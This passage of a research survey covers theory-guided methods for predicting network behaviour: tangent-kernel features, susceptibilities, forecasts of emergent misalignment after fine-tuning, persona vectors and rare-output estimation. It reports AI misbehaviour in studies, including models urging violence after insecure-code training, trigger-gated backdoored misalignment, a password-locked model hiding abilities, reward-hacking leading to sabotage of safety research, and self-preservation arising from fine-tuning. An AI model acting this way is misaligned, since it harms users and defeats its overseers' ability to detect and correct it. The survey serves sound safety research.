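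### Directions of the tangent kernel

Lin looks for features in the empirical tangent kernel, which is the neural tangent kernel of an ordinary trained network. This kernel gives two inputs a high score if the same small change to the weights would move the network's outputs for both in the same direction.

Suppose four passages of text give this table:

| | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Passage 4 |
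|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passage 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The kernel's leading eigenvectors are proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), with eigenvalues of 4 and 2. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every passage, so it can serve as a candidate feature. If a noun comes next in the first two passages and a verb in the other two, the eigenvectors separate nouns from verbs without any grammatical labels.

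In Lin's two-layer network for adding a and b modulo 29, the eigenvalues fell into two blocks of 56, each the right size for two families of 28 sine and cosine waves. The first block matched the waves in a and in b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. The overlap with the a + b family was 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random directions. In a transformer that used only two frequencies, the leading directions matched those two.

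The first block was there before training, and Lin suggests that one could perhaps have used it to predict that the network would use waves. But the block could not have shown whether the network would generalise, because the kernel before training does not depend on the answers.

The more realistic test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, and 1,024 passages from simple stories. Lin took the 25 leading kernel directions at each layer and looked for the best match to each of 14 grammatical features of the word the model predicted next. The baseline used 25 directions per layer from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. The scores below come from passages that Lin did not use to choose the match. A score is the chance that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

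| Feature of the predicted word | Kernel | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better on 13 of the 14 features, with an average advantage of 0.034 across all 14. This advantage is consistent but small, and the other method takes much less computation. For a somewhat smaller model, storing the gradients for 1,000 passages and 100 possible outputs would take about 40,000 gigabytes, so Lin had to use an approximation that avoids this. Few people would have thought the kernel worth trying without the theory of wide networks, although the theory does not strictly cover these networks. The method does not yet help much in predicting generalisation, apart from the change in the kernel around the time of grokking.

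### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how much one component of a network would respond if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text or towards a particular word in a particular context. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed the method from singular learning theory.

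The obvious way to measure the response would be to retrain the network on the altered data. In the Bayesian version of learning, this is unnecessary, because the response to a small change depends on how the network's losses vary together under the original data. For a component C and a token y after the context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss on all the data. φ is the rise in L above its value at the trained weights when only C's weights vary. The researcher estimates the covariance by shaking the weights at random, as for the LLC.

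For example, suppose three random changes to an attention head raise the average loss L by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss ℓ on one token by 0.11, 0.22 and 0.33. The difference ℓ − L then rises by 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. The covariance between the changes in L and in ℓ − L is about 0.0007, so χ is about −0.0007. A negative value suggests the head helps to predict this token, because changes that damage the head also make the token harder to predict. A positive value would suggest the head makes the prediction worse.

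Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, and used PCA to summarise them. The first component accounted for at least 95% of the variation in each layer. It was much the same for every head and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the induction circuit's heads from the rest in all four versions of the model they trained. This circuit continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Earlier researchers had already found it by switching heads off, so the result mainly shows that the method works. But susceptibilities do contain different information from the effects of switching heads off, since the two were barely correlated on the same tokens.

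*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) follows susceptibilities through training in the same kind of model, and examines structure related to spacing as well as the induction circuit. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context, using the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They found 510 clusters, such as words that begin a sentence, exponents in formulas and brackets after a function name. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a slightly larger Pythia model. The other half could be structure that autoencoders miss, but the comparison does not establish that.

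A researcher without the theory might have thought of perturbing a head's weights and recording the losses, but would have been less likely to choose this covariance or have any reason to interpret it as the effect of changing the data.

### Using susceptibilities to change what a network learns

If susceptibilities show how a change in the data affects a network, it should be possible to work backwards from a desired effect to the data that would produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026) tried this in *Patterning*. They first identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in the two-layer transformer. The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the training loss ignored these tokens, and it formed sooner when the loss weighted them two or four times as heavily. This is not very surprising, because many of the tokens continue repeated sequences, and training that doesn't reward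 predicting such tokens does little to teach a network to copy.

Their second experiment is more relevant to generalisation. It used the bracket task from Li and colleagues, in which a network can fit the training data by counting brackets or by checking that they nest correctly. A Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC if both fit equally well, so Wang and Murfet measured how giving more weight to each training string would change the LLC of networks that had learned either rule. They then added strings that should make one rule more complex than the other. Both rules labelled every added string correctly, so the new data still did not determine which rule was right.

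They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on strings where the nesting rule and the counting rule disagree. A score of 1 means a network follows the nesting rule, and 0 means it counts.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings meant to favour counting | 0.004 |
| With extra strings meant to favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes were in the predicted direction, and with the first set of extra strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This is the best evidence from these methods that a measurement suggested by theory can improve predictions about untested inputs.

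But the explanation was only half right. The strings meant to favour nesting should have raised the LLC of the counting networks, but the LLC fell for both kinds of network, and fell further for those that used nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the theory's linear approximation may not hold for changes this large. The method also needed networks that had already learned each rule, and a test to tell those networks apart, so it could not have revealed a rule that nobody had thought of.

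Someone might also have guessed the result without the theory. The strings that favoured counting were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, which a network can detect by counting alone. The strings that favoured nesting had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but for much of their length there had been more closing than opening brackets so far, which is an obvious sign of bad nesting. A good baseline would be to ask people to choose the extra strings by hand and measure how often their choices shift the networks in the intended direction.

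### PIRAMID's plans and results

PIRAMID, whose work on tangent kernels and error geometry came up earlier, is trying to produce such measurements more systematically. It is a division of the non-profit Principles of Intelligence, with one team for learning theory, led by Dmitry Vaintrob, one for interpretability tools and one for artificial datasets whose hidden structure is known. PIRAMID plans to use theory to decide what to measure, the tools to measure it in real networks, and the datasets to check whether the theory and tools are right.

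When it launched, PIRAMID said it aimed to produce, within a few months, a case study that goes from a toy model to a real one, in which a statistic suggested by theory predicts and explains generalisation or an important change in ability. Such a study would be direct evidence that theory gets more out of measurements. PIRAMID did not report one in its later progress update, but set targets for the following 6 to 12 months. It wants to extend its work on error geometry and find a better definition of a feature, which it would test by trying to recover a known logical circuit from a network trained to reproduce it. It also hopes to detect features that a network has acquired but does not yet show in its behaviour.

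PIRAMID's results so far are mostly about finding features and changing behaviour. The data team trained a network on artificial data with a known hierarchy of hidden variables, and found that linear probes could recover these variables more easily from the activations than from the raw inputs. The tools team has a method that searches for small changes to a network's weights that greatly change its behaviour. Using fewer than 64 prompts, the method recovered 85% of the performance of a version of Llama 3 70B that hid its abilities unless the prompt contained a password. These results could be useful for safety whether or not the theory succeeds, but PIRAMID has not yet used them to predict how a network will behave on new inputs.

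## Which behaviour a fine-tuned language model learns

When Wang and Murfet used extra training strings to steer networks towards one of two bracket rules, they knew both rules and had a test to distinguish them. Developers who fine-tune a language model, by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually don't know the possible rules and have no such test. Their examples show how the model should answer one kind of request, but are consistent with many ways of answering other requests. Which of these ways the model learns depends on its inductive bias, and it can learn an alarming one.

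### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), when the model was then asked questions unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. This spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated topics is called emergent misalignment.

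The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of flawed code, presented as material for a security course, and most of the misalignment disappeared. So the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect, and the assistant's intentions, as implied by the examples, seem to matter. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and it was misaligned only then, so tests without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

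At least two behaviours fit the original training examples. The model could write insecure code when asked for code, or it could be malicious in general. As with the bracket networks, more examples of the same kind would still fit both behaviours.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others report that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) write in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* that the field has repeatedly been surprised in this way, which suggests to them that its forecasts rest on rules of thumb from earlier experiments. Since the original result, researchers have also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical and financial advice, and by rewarding cheating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, describes a model that learned to cheat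 on coding tasks during training at Anthropic, and then attempted sabotage when the company had it work on a real codebase for safety research.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo, Turner and others tried to explain why models learn the general behaviour rather than the narrow one. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, with little change to its other answers if training also penalises changes outside the chosen subject. They then compared the two solutions for efficiency, measured by how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the model, and stability, measured by how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs that change. The general solution did better on both.

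Efficiency in this sense is close to Varma and colleagues' idea of an efficient circuit, and stability resembles flatness. A plausible explanation for the result is that a model which already represents bad behaviour in general can fit the examples by amplifying that representation. The narrow solution also requires the model to learn when not to amplify it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for better-behaved solutions by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. They found none that clearly stood out. When tested on at least 200 questions, no run was more than about 4 points better aligned, on a 100-point scale, than a run with higher training loss. One would expect this if the general solution is much easier to reach, but the researchers acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the same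 minimum.

Efficiency and stability are hard to use for forecasting because measuring them requires both the narrow and the general solution, and researchers have to know which other behaviour to suppress to produce the narrow one. A proper test would measure both properties in some models and use the results to predict the outcome in others. Outcomes vary considerably between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was generally worse in larger ones (a correlation of 0.67 with size). The other ten would be hard to explain if the general solution were always easier to learn. Perhaps smaller models have a weaker general representation of bad behaviour for fine-tuning to amplify, and measuring efficiency could test this.

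The same study found that models usually learned the fine-tuning task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. The general solution may therefore be more efficient but no quicker to learn, like the general circuit in Varma and colleagues' account of grokking.

Another possible explanation, from singular learning theory, is that the loss is unusually flat in the directions that lead to misalignment. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by measuring how fast a loss rises along those directions. The loss rose as the distance moved to the power 2.001, whereas a flatter direction would have a higher exponent, such as 4. The method could have detected such flatness, since it measured 4.00 for a direction built to have an exponent of 4. Total curvature was also about seven times higher along the misalignment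 directions than along random ones. These results count against flatness in the original model as the explanation, but they don't contradict the stability result, which concerns models after fine-tuning.

### Persona vectors

A method with much less theory behind it starts from the model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, represents a trait such as malice or flattery as a direction in activation space. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one way to find such a direction. The researchers give the model five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it, pair each instruction with 30 questions, and record the activations. They average the activations for each set of instructions, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1 to get the vector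 v.

To forecast the effect of a dataset, one compares its answers with those the model would have given to the same prompts:

projection difference = (average activation on the training answers − average activation on the model's own answers) · v

Suppose there are only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the average activations are (3, 2) for the training answers and (1, 1) for the model's own answers. The difference is (2, 1), and its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. A dataset with a projection of 0.1 should change the trait much less. This prediction assumes that fine-tuning will move the model towards the activations that the training answers already produce, and that its behaviour will follow.

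The projection difference, calculated before training, predicted well how strongly the model showed the trait afterwards. The researchers also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations along each vector. This shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the trait in the model's answers, but it can only be measured after training. Shifts along the vector for a different trait gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. Much of the predictive power is therefore not specific to the trait, probably because data that make a model worse in one way tend to make it worse in others.

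Other work suggests that such directions help cause the behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment more strongly than any other feature and could be used to predict which models would show it.

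Nadaf found a small set of directions in the unmodified model's activations by running the same answers through it twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to a model without fine-tuning raised the rate from zero to as much as 45.4%.

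The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have removed its ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the directions after fine-tuning instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so a model can apparently also express misalignment without those directions.

Nadaf also made a forecast from the first step of training by calculating, for each of 75 groups of test prompts, how much that step would shift the model's preference from a good answer towards a bad one. The forecast shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with those that later occurred. But most of the correlation reflected how easily the preference on each prompt moved under any fine-tuning, and a first step on harmless chat pushed towards the bad answers at least as strongly as one on insecure code. In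 the models' own written answers, insecure code did not cause more misalignment than the security-course version. A forecast can therefore correlate highly with the shifts across prompts and still fail to predict which dataset is worse.

### Forecasts made before training

Hunter and colleagues compared many ways of forecasting how training a model to show one trait changes its other traits. They trained three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how the other traits changed. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and the changes caused by fine-tuning on example answers.

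| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Average change in the trait when training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the model to show the target trait, without training | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions, best version | 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
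| The effect of the reverse experiment | 0.18 |

The second row is a demanding baseline that ignores what the new training data teach. Almost any fine-tuning moved the models in characteristic ways. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, drifted back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. A prediction of a particular dataset's effect should be more accurate than a forecast of this general drift.

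Some side effects would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation. If fine-tuning selects among human-like characters learned from text, we would expect traits to go together roughly as they do in people. They did to some extent, but copying another model's results gave a much better forecast. Hunter and colleagues used one random seed per experiment, and some of the traits they studied overlap in meaning.

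*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting how new datasets will affect models more capable than any used to build the forecaster. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make each of 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, clearly more common. The researchers scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure increased receives a higher probability than a case where it did not. Leading language models that saw 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

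The researchers' own system scored 0.801. It has a language model investigate the dataset and rate how coherently the examples push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: the rating for the failure in question, the highest rating for any failure, how often the failure had increased in earlier experiments, and how often the target model already showed it. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any failure. Chen and colleagues included that number because earlier work had suggested that emergent misalignment comes from a broad persona rather than a match in topic. They used a finding about the mechanism to decide what to measure, and the measurement worked on new models and data. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.785 when it received the same four numbers, so most of the gain came from knowing what to measure.

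The forecasts concern answers to multiple-choice questions, which may differ from behaviour in conversation. They also cover only failures that someone has already named, and the choice of failures matters. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different rates of each kind, so an accurate forecast of the overall rate may not predict how a model will misbehave.

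### Why reading the data is not enough

Screening the training data for harmful examples may not prevent these problems, because an example's effect can't be reliably judged from its content. The security-course experiment shows that examples containing dangerous material can do little damage, and several results from 2026 show that examples which look harmless can have harmful effects.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) studies models trained on number sequences that another model wrote while showing some trait. Although the numbers were unrelated to the trait, training on them created a direction in the trained model's activations closely aligned with the one behind the trait in the model that wrote them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that a disposition can pass from one model to another through training data even after filtering, and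 later appear in a different setting. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), filtering out training outputs that a judge model classified as misaligned barely changed the final rate of misalignment.

Fine-tuning on even good answers written by people can cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. Part of this misalignment may be the general drift that Hunter and colleagues observed.

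Screening catches some problems, and better signals can improve it. Chen and colleagues used their forecaster to help remove examples from an ordinary chat dataset that had already passed content moderation. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they did better in longer conversations.

### From data to structure to behaviour

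Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that developers need a theory for exactly this situation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models that do equally well on the training data can work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations.
2. Patterns in the training data shape these internal workings.
3. Most methods for aligning models, including fine-tuning and training on human preferences, work by changing the data.
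4. Developers therefore control behaviour only indirectly, and cannot be confident of the result unless they understand how data shape internal structure and how structure determines behaviour.

There is good evidence for the first step, including the bracket networks. In one sense it must be true, because two models that give different answers must differ internally. The useful claim is that researchers can describe this difference much more simply than by listing weights, and still predict behaviour from the description.

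There is also good evidence that fine-tuning data leave recognisable structure in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on from changes in the model's activations. The traces remained detectable even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the original model, before its training as a chatbot. But the datasets were narrow, and the effects of a large and varied one may be much harder to read.

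The link from structure to behaviour is weaker. Nadaf's interventions and the toxic persona feature support it, but other evidence counts against it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and then realigned models. They found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had treated as a sign of emergent misalignment, did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. The models also seemed to realign quickly, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore alignment, a result that now needs to be checked with the same control.

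Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment tests the whole chain, from data to complexity to the rule the network learns, but it was only partly successful. No comparable test exists for emergent misalignment in a large model.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a Bayesian learner with limited data may favour a simpler solution that fits slightly worse, even if the data single out the intended behaviour as the best one. Human values are complicated, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples could well be simpler than the intended behaviour. The paper cites experiments in which transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex, more accurate one, as the theory suggests. But in those experiments the simpler solution generalised and the complex one memorised. The argument also assumes that gradient descent favours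 the same solutions as a Bayesian learner, which *Math for AI safety* calls a central open question. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues offer no measurement showing that aligned behaviour is more complex than the shortcuts.

They answer the objection that trial and error will be enough with Hoogland's comparison to steam engines, and add nuclear reactors as a modern example. For fine-tuned language models, the best forecasts so far come mostly from experience with other models and datasets. There are several theoretical explanations of why models learn the general behaviour, but Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each one with different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them directly.

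Nadaf compared two explanations of misalignment within a single model. If the model treats bad examples as evidence about what kind of character it should be, the same amount of bad data should have a larger effect when it covers more subjects, which should not happen if misalignment is just a by-product of many small changes to the weights. Spreading the data over four subjects raised the likelihood of bad answers by more than the subjects' separate effects could explain, but the result reversed when he also counted changes in the likelihood of good answers. In the answers the model wrote, the four-subject mixture was not reliably worse than a single subject.

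## Predicting rare behaviour from a limited number of tests

Testing a model 10,000 times without a failure does not show that it is safe to use a billion times. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000, and that rate would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. Drawing a stronger conclusion from 10,000 tests requires an assumption about how rare failures relate to ordinary behaviour, or information from inside the network.

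Small tests do miss failures in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several chat models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. But language models normally choose words with some randomness. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request this way, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

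### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a thousand queries all get safe answers, some may have much higher elicitation probabilities than others. The highest probability tends to be higher in a larger set of queries, and Jones and colleagues try to predict by how much.

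Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

−ln p(n) = C / n^k

where C and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose −ln p is 10 for the riskiest query in 100 and 7 for the riskiest in 1,000. The formula gives:

| Queries | −ln p | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
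|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.09 |

In practice they fit the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Averages of many random numbers tend to follow a bell curve, and under fairly general conditions the maxima of such numbers tend to follow one of three other curves. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, leads to the formula above if it describes the quantity −ln(−ln p), which the theory does not guarantee. Jones and colleagues chose this form partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training, reasoning that picking the riskiest of many queries is a kind of optimisation.

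To test the forecasts, they took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries about each, designed to draw out instructions. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, which takes a single run of the model. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to −ln(−ln p) for all the test queries and extrapolated from it. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

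| Forecast quantity | Extreme value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means that a forecast is off by a factor of 50, though the forecasts improved with more test queries. The extreme value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A smaller experiment used real answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the key words. The typical error for the riskiest query was only 0.17, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

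The bell curve is a weak baseline because it depends mostly on ordinary queries, which carry little information about the extremes. A fairer comparison would fit some other simple curve to the same ten queries. Without that, it is hard to tell whether extreme value theory improved the forecasts or whether looking only at the riskiest queries was enough. Jones and colleagues suggest, as future work, checking which of the three curves fits best. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would take six.

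### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The method requires the elicitation probability of each test query, and measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by sampling takes a very large number of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by making an unsafe version of the model. They find a direction for harmfulness in the model's activations, much like a persona vector, and push the activations along it while the model writes. They then use importance sampling, which means they sample answers from the unsafe version and correct the estimate for the change.

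Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 100,000. The original is 10,000 times less likely to give the answer, so each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the answer appears 10 times in 100 samples, the estimate is 10 × 0.0001 / 100, which is the correct one in 100,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The estimates are provably right on average, as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But if it rarely produces some kinds of harmful answer, a small sample will usually miss them and the estimate will be too low.

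*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampling method that leaves the model unchanged. The model writes thousands of answers in parallel, and the method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in sparse groups, drops some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weight of each answer so that the final estimate is still right on average. How well this works depends on the grouping. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and about one continuation in 80,000 was toxic. Grouping the unfinished stories by their toxicity so far was only 0.38 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping them first by the model's activations and later by toxicity was 2.16 times as efficient. The activations evidently contained early signs of where a story was going, although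 using activations from a different layer gave almost no gain over ordinary sampling.

They also compared their method with Angell and colleagues' on three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples for each. Their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, while those from the unsafe version were off by 31% to 129%. The harmful answers in this test had probabilities between 0.25% and 4%, so they were not very rare.

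### Recombining activations

All these sampling methods have to produce examples of the failure, which can be impossible even when its probability is easy to work out. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a particular string, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 1 in 2^256.

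Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict a network's behaviour from its internals. They tested methods for estimating how often a given token would be a transformer's top prediction for the next token. The transformers had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The chosen tokens were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the network, so ordinary sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

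Their main method based on internals, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the network on n random inputs and record the activations from which it calculates its final scores for each token.
2. Rescale the activations so that different directions are uncorrelated and vary equally.
3. Find the smallest activation, measured from the average, that would make the target token win.
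4. Split every recorded activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine each of the n parts with each of the n remainders, and count the share of the n² combinations in which the target token wins.

In a simplified example, there are four inputs, and each part and each remainder is a single number. The target token wins if a part and a remainder add up to at least 10.

| Input | Part | Remainder | Sum |
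|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The token never wins on the four real inputs. Of the 16 combinations of a part and a remainder, only A's part with B's remainder, which sum to 12, reaches the 10 needed to win, so the estimate is 1/16. With 65,536 inputs there are over 4 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities of one in a billion.

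The linking assumption is that the part and the remainder are independent. Rescaling only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. For example, if large parts always came with small remainders, the true probability could be zero.

Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against the results of 4.3 billion random inputs. QLD did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling that searched for inputs that made the token more likely did better still. Before scoring, however, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone using the methods on a real problem would not have. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero.

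Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a measure that allows zeros and needs no adjustment. The methods that searched for inputs often gave the rarest tokens a probability of zero, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. They also introduced a method that fits a distribution to the activations and moves artificial activations towards the target in stages. If a tenth of the activations at each stage reach the next, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than QLD on two of the three networks and about equal on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

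All this evidence comes from networks with at most four layers and 512 activations per position. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their findings hold at modern scale.

### Calculating instead of sampling

ARC's later work aims to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for fully connected networks with random, untrained weights. The average is over inputs that are lists of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

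The method calculates a description of each layer's activations from the description of the layer before. In the simpler version, the description consists of averages, variances and correlations. The method can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes these. Each unit then replaces negative values with zero, and a formula for bell curves gives the new averages and variances. For example, if a unit's value has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 before this step, it has an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 afterwards.

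The results are approximate because the values in later layers do not exactly follow a bell curve. For example, suppose two such units have independent values, and a unit in the next layer adds the first output to −0.5 times the second. Treating the sum as a bell curve gives an average of 0.372 after negative values become zero, which is 15% above the exact value of 0.323. A sum over 256 units is usually much closer to a bell curve than a sum over two. The full method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve, such as lopsidedness. For a network of width n, tracking cumulants up to order K makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/n^K.

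Wu and colleagues compared this method with sampling on networks 256 units wide, using the same amount of computation for each, counted in arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's, and with four it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method began to do worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It also often took longer to run, which ARC attributes to a lack of optimisation.

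They then tested the new method on rare events by estimating how often an output would exceed 3 in networks with four hidden layers. The same amount of computation would have allowed 5,695 samples, which makes sampling useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The new method's error was below 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, and it remained better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

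Theory clearly helped here. An analysis of the errors led the researchers to make two corrections to a more obvious version of the method. When they removed the corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, which the analysis had predicted.

### Where the estimates fail

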